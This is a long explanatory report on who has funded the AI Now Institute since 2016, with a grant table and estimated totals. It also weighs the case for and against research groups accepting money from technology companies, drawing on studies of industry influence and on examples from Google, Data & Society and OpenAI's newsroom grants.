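# The AI Now Institute: who funds it, and how independent it is

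## Who has paid for AI Now since 2016

The AI Now Institute is a policy research group in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies that build it. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, founded it at New York University (NYU) in 2017. Its early work dealt mostly with how institutions use AI. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) urged public agencies to stop using "black box" systems in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) asked for strict regulation of facial recognition. By 2023 the institute's main target was the economic and political power of the largest technology firms. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West now run the institute as co-executive directors. Whittaker,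 now president of the messaging app Signal, is still its chief advisor.

The AI Now Institute says that it has taken no money from corporate donors since mid-2022 and that its current funding comes from foundations. Much of the foundation money is easy to check grant by grant, but there is almost no public record of the corporate money from its early years. This is partly because US private foundations must list the grants they pay in their public tax returns, while a company that gives money directly to a university centre has no such duty. The larger foundations also run searchable grant databases.

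### From New York University to a charity of its own

AI Now began as a public symposium. NYU's Information Law Institute and the White House held it on 7 July 2016, with Crawford and Whittaker as co-chairs, according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*. The MacArthur Foundation, a large Chicago grant-maker, supported the event with a $25,000 grant. A second symposium took place at the MIT Media Lab in July 2017. On 15 November 2017 NYU celebrated the launch of the institute, with six of the university's schools as partners, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*.

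While AI Now was part of New York University (NYU), its funders made their grants to the university. The MacArthur Foundation therefore lists its early awards for AI Now under NYU, among more than twenty grants that include money for migration workshops and studies of public schools. NYU's accounts cover the whole university, so they are little help in working out what the institute had to spend.

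AI Now's legal home changed in 2022. That April, the Ford Foundation approved $170,000 for the "AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee". The foundation used the same name for its next grant and listed the grantee as Aspiration, a San Francisco non-profit. Aspiration was AI Now's fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project with no charitable status of its own. The foundation signs its agreement with the sponsor, which answers for how the project spends the money, usually keeps a percentage as a fee, and files one tax return for itself and all its projects. This lets a small group receive charitable grants quickly, without first obtaining a tax exemption.

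It also makes the money harder to follow. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, lists $100,000 to "AI Now, a project of Aspiration" in June 2023 and $150,000 to just "Aspiration" that November. Aspiration has many projects, and the MacArthur Foundation alone has funded four besides AI Now since 2024. The $150,000 could have gone to any of Aspiration's projects or to Aspiration itself, so it should not be counted as AI Now's money.

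AI Now says it has been an "independent organization" since mid-2022. It broke with the university then, but it legally remained a project of another charity for about three more years. A copy of its About page whose newest item dates from 14 October 2025 still names Aspiration as fiscal sponsor. In November 2025 the Ford Foundation approved a grant to "AI Now Institute Inc", which may have been incorporated earlier. The institute now describes itself as a 501(c)(3), the US tax code's category for charities. Its team, counting fellows and advisers, has grown from 14 people on the older page to 21 on the current one.

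### The foundation grants

Foundations give money on different terms. General support, also called core or flexible support, is a grant that the recipient may spend on its work as a whole. MacArthur's $1.5 million grant of 2017, which ran for four years and three months, is AI Now's clearest example. A purpose-bound grant is made for a stated project, post or subject. In October 2017, for example, the Ford Foundation gave AI Now $250,000 to create one job, a Civil Rights Program Associate who would guide research on AI and civil rights.

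You can't always tell from a funder's label which kind a grant is. In 2019 the Ford Foundation gave what it called core support, but for only one part of the institute, its policy research programme. MacArthur describes its $300,000 grant of 2025 as "flexible support" and mentions AI Now's work on national security and geopolitics in the same sentence. On paper, grants like these leave the recipient free, but both sides know roughly what the money is for.

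The largest award before 2026 came in 2019, when the Sloan Foundation gave NYU $1,999,053 for a three-year study of the datasets that developers use to train and test AI systems: where they came from, how they changed, and who used them. Whittaker, Crawford and the NYU law professor Jason Schultz were to do the work, with Schultz as the named investigator. Whether this counts as AI Now's money is a judgement call, since the grant supports a project by the institute's founders and a colleague but does not name the institute as its recipient. The total below includes it because AI Now has listed Sloan among its past funders. Without it, the total would be $6,764,500.

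Two further grants came from pooled funds, which combine money from several donors. The older fund is the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, active from 2017 to 2022. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) evaluated it for the Miami Foundation, the fund's fiscal manager. They put its capital at $26 million, with $10 million each from Luminate, a philanthropic organisation founded by the Omidyar Group, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, $5 million from the Knight Foundation and $1 million from the Hewlett Foundation. Their list of projects includes $662,000 for AI Now at NYU. When Omidyar Network (2017) announced the first round of grants, it said the purpose was research on AI in critical infrastructure, especially bias, data collection and healthcare. The evaluators credit the project with the 2017 symposium and with AI Now's work on algorithmic impact assessments, a procedure for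 holding public agencies to account for the automated systems they use.

Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board at the time. He gave as an individual, so his gift is not corporate funding, meaning money from a company or one of its units, but it is about as close as a private gift can come. If every grantee had received money from each donor in proportion to the donor's contribution, roughly $255,000 of AI Now's $662,000 would have come from him.

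The newer pool, Humanity AI, gave AI Now $500,000 for policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Omidyar Network announced the same round in May 2026. Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network and the Mozilla Foundation are among the pool's ten founding partners, and all four have also funded AI Now directly, so the pool adds fewer new funders than its list of members suggests. A few months earlier, MacArthur had announced $2 million for AI Now's work on national security. It described that grant as "aligned" with Humanity AI but paid it from its own funds, so the $2 million is separate from the $500,000.

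| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MacArthur Foundation | New York University | $25,000 | 2016 AI Now Symposium |
| 2017 | MacArthur Foundation | New York University | $10,000 | 2017 AI Now Symposium |
| 2017 | MacArthur Foundation | New York University | $1,500,000 | General support |
| 2017 | Ford Foundation | New York University | $250,000 | A civil rights post |
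| From 2017 | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, per Etulain and colleagues | New York University | $662,000 | Research on AI in critical infrastructure |
| 2018 | MacArthur Foundation | New York University | $15,000 | Workshop on litigation over algorithmic decisions |
| 2019 | MacArthur Foundation | New York University | $40,000 | Two more such workshops, in the US and the EU |
| 2019 | Ford Foundation | New York University | $250,000 | Core support for the policy research programme |
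| 2019 | Sloan Foundation | New York University | $1,999,053 | Study of AI datasets |
| 2022 | Ford Foundation | AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee | $170,000 | Core support for research on the ethics and regulation of AI |
| 2023 | Omidyar Network | Aspiration | $100,000 | None stated |
| 2023–24 | Ford Foundation | Aspiration | $575,000 | Core support for research on concentrated power in the technology industry |
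| 2025 | MacArthur Foundation | Aspiration | $300,000 | Flexible support |
| 2025 | Ford Foundation | AI Now Institute Inc | $367,500 | General support for research on concentrated power in the technology industry |
| 2026 | MacArthur Foundation | AI Now Institute | $2,000,000 | Work on national security and AI |
| 2026 | Humanity AI, per Ford Foundation | AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Policy research on labour, climate and government |
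| | **Total** | | **$8,763,553** | |

The total is a minimum. It counts awards, several of which cover more than one year, and does not show what AI Now spent in any given year. MacArthur accounts for 44% of it, and MacArthur, Sloan and Ford together account for 86%. About $3.2 million was labeled general, core or flexible support, and about $5.5 million was for a named project, post or subject. Omidyar Network states no purpose for its $100,000.

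The funding has also been uneven over time. No award in the table dates from 2020 or 2021, although MacArthur's long grant and the Sloan and Ford grants were still running for some or all of that period. AI Now received fairly modest sums after it left NYU, but its two grants in 2026 total $2.5 million, well above the roughly $1.5 million it received in the previous four years.

The Ford Foundation's database lists a $0 grant to Aspiration for AI Now, approved in February 2025 and running until January 2027, with the same description as the 2023–24 grant. Nine months after approving it, Ford gave the $367,500 to the new charity. Ford had probably promised money through Aspiration and moved it once AI Now could receive it directly. But Ford gives no explanation, and the dates don't quite match, since the later grant ends in October 2026.

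The total excludes a larger figure because it is unconfirmed. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Now Institute*, an entry in a directory of technology projects, lists $1.5 million from Luminate in 2017 twice. The repetition looks more like a data-entry error than a second grant. Even one grant is doubtful, because the amount and year match MacArthur's general support grant and somebody may have entered the wrong funder. Luminate had also put $10 million into the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, and some of that money reached AI Now through the pool. A matching entry in Luminate's own grant database, last updated in September 2024, or in Omidyar Network's records would settle the question. If the grant is real and separate, the total rises to about $10.3 million.

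### Microsoft, DeepMind and Google

The best evidence of corporate funding is second-hand. It comes from InfluenceWatch, a database of advocacy groups from the conservative Capital Research Center, which copied the funders from AI Now's About page in June 2024. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute* lists the current funders as the Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Omidyar Network and Luminate. It lists the past funders as MacArthur, Pivotal Ventures, Microsoft Research, DeepMind, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, Sloan, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Minderoo Foundation.

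InfluenceWatch's list of AI Now's funders is credible, although the site is unsympathetic to the groups it profiles and the entry makes at least one clear mistake, dating AI Now's formation to 2007. The list comes from the institute's own page, and five of the names on it (Ford, Omidyar Network, MacArthur, Sloan and the pooled initiative) match grants that the funders or their evaluators have published. There is little reason to think that the two corporate names are wrong.

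The list gives no amounts, dates or purposes. Neither the introduction to the 2017 report nor the page about the institute in the 2018 report names any funder. If AI Now's statement about mid-2022 is accurate, the company money had stopped by then, so it came at some point in the previous six years or so.

The window is probably narrower for DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In October 2017 the company set up a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that the unit would "conduct and fund" interdisciplinary research and praised an article by Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo as groundbreaking, but they announced no grant to AI Now. *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017), a copy of a story from The Verge, lists AI Now among the academic groups the unit would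 work with, and Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* counts nine such partnerships with research institutions.

When AI Now was opening, DeepMind had a budget for outside research and a planned partnership with the institute, and AI Now later named DeepMind as a funder. This suggests that the money dates from the partnership, in late 2017 or soon after. But the partnership may not have involved a payment, and DeepMind may have supported the institute at some other time.

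Microsoft Research's contribution is even less clear. Crawford worked there when she co-chaired the 2016 symposium, and she still listed it as an affiliation in December 2018. An employer can support a project with money, but also by providing staff time or a venue, or by covering the costs of an event. AI Now lists its current funders as "supporters", which could cover any of these. InfluenceWatch refers to "funding", but without an amount there is no way to tell whether Microsoft's share was a few thousand dollars for a symposium or a substantial part of the early budget.

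DeepMind's money counts as corporate funding, and it came from a company that Google owned. No direct grant from Google to AI Now appears in the 2024 list, the foundations' databases, the openings of the two annual reports or DeepMind's announcement. Google paid Whittaker a salary and Microsoft paid Crawford one, because both kept their company jobs while they built the institute. The title pages of the 2017 and 2018 reports print the two affiliations side by side. Those salaries raise a question about conflicts of interest, but they were wages and not grants to AI Now. How much of the paid time went into the institute's work is unknown.

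### Amounts still missing

This report has no amounts for several foundations that AI Now has named as funders. Those current in 2024 include the Open Society Foundations, founded by the financier George Soros, and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Past funders include Pivotal Ventures, the company through which Melinda French Gates invests and gives; the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest; and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which works on health. The only amount for Omidyar Network is $100,000 in 2023, but it may have given more than once, since the 2024 list names it as a current supporter. Any of these funders could have made a grant as large as MacArthur's or one that only covered the costs of a workshop. Some of them may well have funded AI Now in 2020 and 2021, the years for which this report lists no grants.

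The total also doesn't draw on any tax filing by AI Now Institute Inc. US charities of any size file an annual return with their income, spending and top salaries. A return from the new charity would give the first figure for AI Now's whole income, which could be compared with the published grants. It might not show where the rest of the income came from, because the law lets most charities other than private foundations withhold their donors' names from the public copy.

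## The case for refusing technology companies' money

The AI Now Institute's ban on corporate donations, in force since mid-2022, covers every industry, including "the tech industry we aim to hold accountable". Further down its About page, AI Now says a little less firmly that it "does not currently take" corporate funding, which leaves it free to do so later.

The page gives no reason for the change or its timing. The word "accountable" suggests one, since a group that wants to hold companies to account has a conflict of interest if they fund it. The change also coincided with AI Now's departure from NYU and came about six months after Whittaker published a sharp attack on the industry's influence over research.

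### What a ban stops and what it leaves

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, a six-page essay in *Interactions*, a magazine for computing researchers, Whittaker (2021) argued that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control, not from scientific breakthroughs. Universities that want to study modern AI therefore depend on the companies they may need to criticise. She compared this with the US military's power over American science during the Cold War, when academics who dissented suffered for it. She calls the result capture, meaning that those who study or regulate an industry come to serve its interests, whether or not they intend to.

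Several different mechanisms are at work in this argument, and a ban on donations affects them very differently.

Technology companies can influence research by choosing which questions to fund. In a passage that the sociologist Antonio Casilli circulated on a mailing list, Whittaker accuses them of "funding and elevating their weakest critics", often AI ethics groups that take the industry's present form as given. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen without anyone being dishonest. In "industrial selection", a company funds researchers whose views and methods already suit it, then leaves them alone. Grants lead to publications, and publications to promotion, so the favoured views gain prestige over time. A ban on company money prevents this at AI Now but not in the rest of the field, because a company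 can give the same money to somebody else.

Researchers may also censor themselves to keep their support. A ban deals with this mechanism best, because a group with no corporate grant has none to lose, but self-censorship is also the hardest mechanism to observe. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, point to Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry and has said little about the ethical problems its funders cause. But they concede that the silence may have other causes. Even without a grant, a researcher who hopes for a job at a company, or for access to its data, has a reason to soften criticism of it.

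A ban on technology companies' money does not reduce their control over data and computing power. The companies' own scientists usually sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, so outsiders see mostly what the companies choose to release. AI Now needs less computing power to write a policy report than a laboratory needs to train a model, but it still has to write about systems whose details only the companies know.

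Finally, a company can dismiss a critic who works for it, and a ban on donations does not prevent this. AI Now's policy, as worded, is about funding. It does not mention dual affiliation, which means holding posts at a company and a research institute at the same time, as both of AI Now's founders once did.

One objection to Whittaker is that more companies hold power than she suggests. In *The steep cost of capture*, a blog post about her essay, Shah (2025) notes that newer firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also assembled the data, computing power and staff to build leading models. He accepts that this does not make researchers any less dependent on the industry's goodwill. The case for refusing its money rests on that dependence, however many companies there are.

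### Google and its critics

The best-known case began in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company. She left after a conflict over a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reports that Gebru said Google had fired her, while its AI chief, Jeff Dean, said she had offered to resign. Some academics who volunteer as conference reviewers began refusing to review Google's papers.

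About three months later Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. The company's reported reason was that she had used automated scripts to look for emails showing mistreatment of Gebru. A little over a week later, the organisers of FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, suspended Google's sponsorship for 2021, according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*. Google had sponsored the three previous conferences.

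On 10 May 2021, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that support under-represented researchers, went further and announced in a joint statement that they were ending their sponsorship relationship with Google. The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021) reports that Queer in AI had received only $20,000 from the company in the past year and Widening NLP only $15,000, but gives no figure for Black in AI. None of the three had turned down a corporate sponsor before.

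Their refusal was narrower than AI Now's policy and closer to a boycott. It applied only to Google and was to last until the company addressed the harm they said it had caused. Mohamed Abdalla, co-author of *The Grey Hoodie Project*, told the New Statesman (2021) that such refusals are rare because, unless everyone acts, whoever goes first loses the money and is the most likely to be harmed. He proposed a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities.

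Gebru and Mitchell were employees, so their departures are only indirect evidence about grants. An employer can hold back a paper before publication and dismiss the researcher who wrote it. A donor to an outside institute usually can't do either, though it can decline to renew a grant. The episode shows how Google reacted to research on a product it cared about. Applying it to grants requires assuming that the people who award the company's outside money share its preferences. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that grant decisions may go through public relations checks like those Google used for its own researchers, but they offer no example.

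Luke Stark, an academic outside the company, turned down a Google research award that spring, according to SouthGATV's *Google wants to give researchers money*. But he did so in solidarity with Gebru and Mitchell, not because Google had interfered with his own work.

A better parallel for AI Now is New America, a Washington think tank that counted Google among its big donors. In an interview with ProMarket, someone who had worked on New America's events described pressure to reframe the panels at one event and to give other organisations a say. Earlier events had attacked Walmart, Anheuser-Busch and Amazon without trouble, and the interviewee thought this one was treated differently because it named Google. This is one side's account, but if it is right, a donor's presence made a research organisation nervous about its own work, which is what a ban is meant to prevent.

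Whittaker, then AI Now's faculty director, predicted a clearer split between institutions like hers and research inside the companies, in a press story excerpted in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when Google ousted Timnit Gebru*. Gebru soon founded an independent institution, the Distributed AI Research Institute. It started with $3.7 million from five philanthropic funders, including MacArthur and Ford, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*. This funding made it practical for her to refuse company money.

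### How common are the ties?

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could establish the funding of 149, of whom 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had. That rose to 32 of 33 when they also counted graduate study funded by these companies and any past employment at them, including internships.

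The 97% figure depends on a very broad definition and leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose ties were unknown. Missing data also affect the narrower measure. The share of all 267 professors with company grants could be anywhere from 29% to 73%, depending on how many of those with unknown funding had them. Direct company funding was as common among all the professors working on AI (48 of 83, or 58%) as among the ethics researchers. That looks more like an industry with a general interest in AI than a campaign aimed at its critics, at least at these four elite universities.

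Later studies use far larger samples. Bosten and Kleinberg's *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing. It counted company affiliations, not grants, and found at least one author with such an affiliation on 28% of the papers overall and on more than a third of those from 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas's *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The industry-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

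Gnewuch and Ruas also compared the papers by source of funding. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another and to favour recent work. Company money goes to influential research, or helps make it influential, but citation counts don't measure whether the money changed researchers' conclusions.

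Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) look more directly at the content of research in *Open Science, Closed Models*. They classified 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 by how they used AI models. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits, which companies give researchers to spend on their own platforms, were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use a model that anyone can download. Donated hardware and time on shared supercomputers were associated with slightly more use of such models. One plausible explanation is that researchers can run any model on a donated chip but can spend a credit with only one vendor.

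The finding about credits is fragile. Model size explains about half of the gap, and among papers with complete data on the authors' countries, the gap shrinks to 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The study is also of limited use for judging AI Now's policy because its "private" funding category includes philanthropic foundations, so a grant from the Ford Foundation would fall into the same group as one from Google.

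### Do the ties change the findings?

The strongest sign that company money affects technology research is in the choice of topic. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had authors with recent links to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, employment or collaboration, but only 20% revealed such a link to readers.

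If company ties had no bearing on what researchers studied, about half the articles on each topic should have had them. That was roughly true of mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. But ties were more common than expected in research on how users share misinformation, and scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. One would expect this pattern if company support drew attention away from the product's design and towards its users. The study could not determine whether ties changed researchers' interests or companies picked researchers who already had those interests. It also did not test whether tied and independent researchers reach different findings on the same topic.

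Two of the four authors belong to a university centre that, as they disclose, has received money and cloud credits from Microsoft. The funding evidently did not stop them from publishing a paper that is awkward for Microsoft.

Some evidence points to a double standard in company research. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold when they reported that the platform improved well-being. Joint studies with academics on possible harm to the 2020 US election used a much stricter one. One result, a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, was not significant under the stricter threshold but would have been under the looser one. However, stricter tests are normal when a study checks many outcomes at once, so the contrast is suggestive at best. It also concerns research that Meta carried out or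 took part in, which is very different from a donation to an institute.

There is even less evidence for policy writing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article on AI regulation, including a Meta vice president, had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. Readers should have known about these affiliations, but the affiliations alone don't show whether the five would have written anything different without them.

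Frequent ties are weak evidence of distortion in every case, because companies like to fund people who are already successful, and in some fields nearly everyone successful has taken their money. A study would have to compare how funded and unfunded researchers answer the same question to detect an effect on their conclusions. None of these studies of AI and social media does that.

Medical researchers have often compared the results of industry-funded studies with those of other studies. In 2012 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined 48 such comparisons covering research on drugs and devices. Industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent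 studies favoured a treatment, about 66 of every 100 industry-funded ones would. Sponsored studies were also more likely to conclude that a therapy was beneficial, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that a 2017 update covered 75 studies and more than 8,000 trials, and found results similar to those of earlier reviews.

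Part of the explanation seems to be that the conclusions of sponsored studies went beyond what their data justified. Sponsored and unsponsored studies did not differ on other measures of quality, such as the risk of bias in the design, so ordinary checks on method may not catch the problem.

More recent figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone, and in 80% of those that also had other funders. But the pattern is less consistent in surgery, where five of eleven studies found a link between sponsorship and positive results.

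Drug trials may be a poor guide to policy research. A trial tests a particular product, often one the sponsor sells, and reviewers can code its result as favourable or not. A report on market power has no comparable result, because two honest authors can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to break up a company. That leaves no neutral finding to measure bias against. A company that supports an institute's general work also has less control than one that pays for a trial of its own drug. These differences might make the effect of corporate funding smaller in policy research. They might equally make it larger, because policy writers rarely publish a protocol in advance and readers can't see which topics they avoided. The medical evidence makes it reasonable to worry about corporate funding, but it can't show how much AI Now gained by giving it up.

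### What researchers face after refusing

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed its members, who do not take money from the largest technology companies, for its report *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, published in October 2026. Of the AI researchers surveyed, 72% named a lack of transparency from AI developers as a major barrier to their work. Money was the pressure that members faced most consistently. In the previous year's survey, 85% called funding their most significant challenge, according to the AoIR mailing list's *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*.

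Whittaker's argument is weak as a case for refusal because the companies still control the information, and a researcher who refuses their money has less to spend on looking for it. The survey's findings fit this weakness, but the survey has no comparison group, and researchers who take company money may find AI developers just as secretive. The coalition's announcement also gives no sample size, and people who join a campaign for better access to data are likely to regard access as a problem.

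The coalition isn't an independent source of support for AI Now's position either, because MacArthur has funded both groups and Aspiration, AI Now's former fiscal sponsor, has also sponsored the coalition. Of the researchers surveyed, 55% said their personal safety was getting worse. The coalition also describes small non-profits facing aggressive subpoenas from large AI companies, which refusing those companies' donations does not prevent.

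## The case for taking company money under safeguards

Opponents of outright bans think a group can take a company's money and still criticise the company. They argue that refusing the money leaves useful work undone, and that an organisation can protect its findings in other ways. It can tell readers who paid, find enough donors to survive losing any one of them, and keep all of them out of decisions about what to publish.

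### Tofel on OpenAI's gifts to newsrooms

Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, takes this position on journalism. Richard Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom. OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, many times what Microsoft or Google gave. Part came from OpenAI's own fund and part through two intermediaries, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. Tofel discloses that both are occasional clients.

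He argues that a newsroom that bans certain donors gives people reason to doubt it can cover those donors fairly, and seems to endorse everyone it doesn't ban. At ProPublica he would have accepted a donation from the Koch interests, which are major conservative donors, but never received one. He also sees little reason to refuse companies in particular, because almost all major donors got their money from a successful company.

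The argument about fairness matters less for AI Now, which openly aims to hold one industry to account, than for a newsroom like ProPublica, which needs readers to believe that it would treat any company alike. Tofel himself weakens the argument about where donors' money comes from. He is "far less concerned" about gifts from individuals who grow rich from AI, because there will be many of them with varying motives, while a company's duty is to its shareholders. AI Now draws much the same line when it refuses money from companies but accepts it from foundations, although some foundations have business ties.

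Tofel spends more of his essay on cautions than on his defence. He thinks OpenAI gives mainly for marketing and public relations, and perhaps to soften demands for regulation and taxes that he considers urgent. The company spent about as much trying to influence a single Manhattan congressional primary as it has given newsrooms through Lenfest over several years. It is also in court defending its use of news articles, so newsrooms are taking money from a legal adversary.

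Tofel expects the money to stop eventually, as it did with earlier technology donors. Facebook paid for a good deal of news, then sharply cut the amount of news that reached its users. Google largely reversed course too, in his view because it saw too little gratitude from news organisations and growing support for regulation, especially in Canada. If he is right about Google, the example counts against his own position, since it shows a company withdrawing money over a policy view. A newsroom can treat such a gift as a windfall, but a small policy institute that pays salaries with it has more to lose, because its work is to produce policy views.

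Tofel says newsrooms should tell readers when an AI company ultimately paid for a project, even if the money passed through an intermediary. He also wants newsrooms to spend more on investigating AI companies as they take more money from them, and to point out compromises by colleagues elsewhere. He trusts editors to resist funders because he has often seen them do it, but he admits that larger gifts bring more temptation. He offers no comparison of coverage before and after OpenAI's grants.

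### Data & Society's gift policy

Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance*, from April 2023, describes a formal version of these safeguards in AI Now's field. Data & Society is a non-profit that studies the social effects of data and automation, and Microsoft funded its start. Its published list of funders has only Microsoft and Microsoft Research for 2013, but 13 entries for 2014, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. In 2017, the year of Microsoft's final grant, Microsoft and Microsoft Research were two of 15 entries.

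Data & Society's first year is probably the best evidence that refusing company money has a downside. Microsoft was its only listed funder that year, and without Microsoft it might have opened later or not at all. The list of funders gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how quickly Microsoft's share of the budget fell.

Data & Society's gift policy dates from January 2020, more than two years after Microsoft's last grant, so it does not explain why that funding ended. Under the policy, Data & Society judges each donor separately, looking at the donor's ethics, the other groups the donor supports and any conditions on the gift. It must know who the donor is, but will keep the name from the public on request. It turns down donors whose reputation or conduct clearly conflicts with its values, or whose money might raise doubts about its independence. It also publishes its tax returns, its audited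 accounts and the names of donors who give more than $10,000.

Data & Society's policy does not exclude companies as such, which makes it more flexible than AI Now's ban but harder to check. An outsider who found a company's grant in AI Now's accounts would know that the institute had broken its ban. The same grant to Data & Society might comply with its policy, and the outsider would have to trust the staff's judgement of the donor.

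No large technology company appears on the funder list as a direct donor after 2017. But the entries for 2024, the latest year on the list, include the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, a university centre that IBM supports. By Tofel's rule about intermediaries, readers should know about the IBM connection, which the lab's name makes obvious. It is unclear whether Data & Society would accept a grant directly from a technology company in 2026, but the 2023 criteria don't rule it out.

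### AI Now's first years as a test

AI Now had close ties to three companies in its early years. Its founders still worked at Microsoft and Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, sat on its advisory board. Microsoft Research and DeepMind were also among the institute's early supporters, though the dates of their support are uncertain. If these ties had kept the institute quiet, its 2017 and 2018 annual reports should have avoided the three companies' most embarrassing projects.

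Whittaker and colleagues criticised Google. They wrote at length about Project Maven, in which Google built AI for the Pentagon's drone surveillance programme. After employees protested, Google decided not to renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven principles for the company's work on AI. Whittaker and colleagues replied that it was unclear who would oversee the principles and that "no ethics board has been named". They also pointed out that Google had promised not to build technology that violates human rights, but had neither cancelled Dragonfly, the censored search engine it was developing for China, nor explained how it fitted that promise.

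The recommendations also went against Google's interests as an employer. Whittaker and colleagues wanted technology companies to let workers refuse projects on ethical grounds, and to protect whistleblowers and workers who organise their colleagues. They published the recommendations about a month after 20,000 Google workers walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment and discrimination, and noted that Google had met only a small portion of the workers' demands.

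These passages are strong evidence that Google did not control the report. They are weaker evidence about the influence of grants, because Google's main known tie to the institute was that it employed Whittaker. The report describes the walkout without mentioning that Whittaker had helped to organise it. She was already in open conflict with Google, so her willingness to criticise it is little evidence of how a less committed author would behave.

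Microsoft and DeepMind are better tests because both supported the institute itself, but there is less criticism of them. The clearest passage on Microsoft in the AI Now Report 2018 concerns a Minnesota university that considered using the company's software to read students' emotions through a webcam. The report asks how a student could contest the result, finds no evidence that the students knew about the pilot, and compares the idea behind such software to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from faces. It also says that Microsoft employees wanted the company to end its contract with the US immigration enforcement agency.

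The report's demand for strict limits on facial recognition is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already called for government regulation of the technology, as Whittaker and colleagues pointed out. But they went well beyond a general call for rules. They wanted communities to have the right to reject facial recognition, and said policymakers should not fund or deploy it in public spaces. Such rules would probably have cost Microsoft sales.

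DeepMind came up in both years because of its work with Britain's National Health Service. Campolo and colleagues wrote that the company had acquired large amounts of very sensitive health data, and that a public backlash and "government censure" followed. A year later, Whittaker and colleagues reported fears that, once DeepMind's Streams app for nurses and doctors moved to Google, the company would break a promise not to share patients' data. Suleyman, one of AI Now's own advisers, had led DeepMind's health work. But both passages are brief and mild. Campolo and colleagues conceded that the project may have needed some of the data, and Whittaker and colleagues wrote only one sentence, about what "some" people feared.

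### What the reports treated lightly

AI Now treated companies with no known tie to it more harshly. Campolo and colleagues spent about two pages on how Uber manipulates its drivers, and also looked closely at Palantir, which sells data analysis to security agencies, and Axon, which sells police body cameras. Their report barely mentions Microsoft except as Crawford's employer. The 2018 report's most sustained criticism was of Amazon, for its facial recognition, its warehouses and a hiring tool that marked down women. AI Now had also joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and more than 30 other groups in asking Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to government agencies.

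There is an innocent explanation for much of this. The ACLU had just published documents about Amazon's sales to police, and new academic research and a long newspaper investigation had examined Uber's treatment of its drivers. Nobody has shown that AI Now ignored anything comparable by Microsoft in those years. Still, AI Now's treatment of Microsoft is the first place to look for signs of caution.

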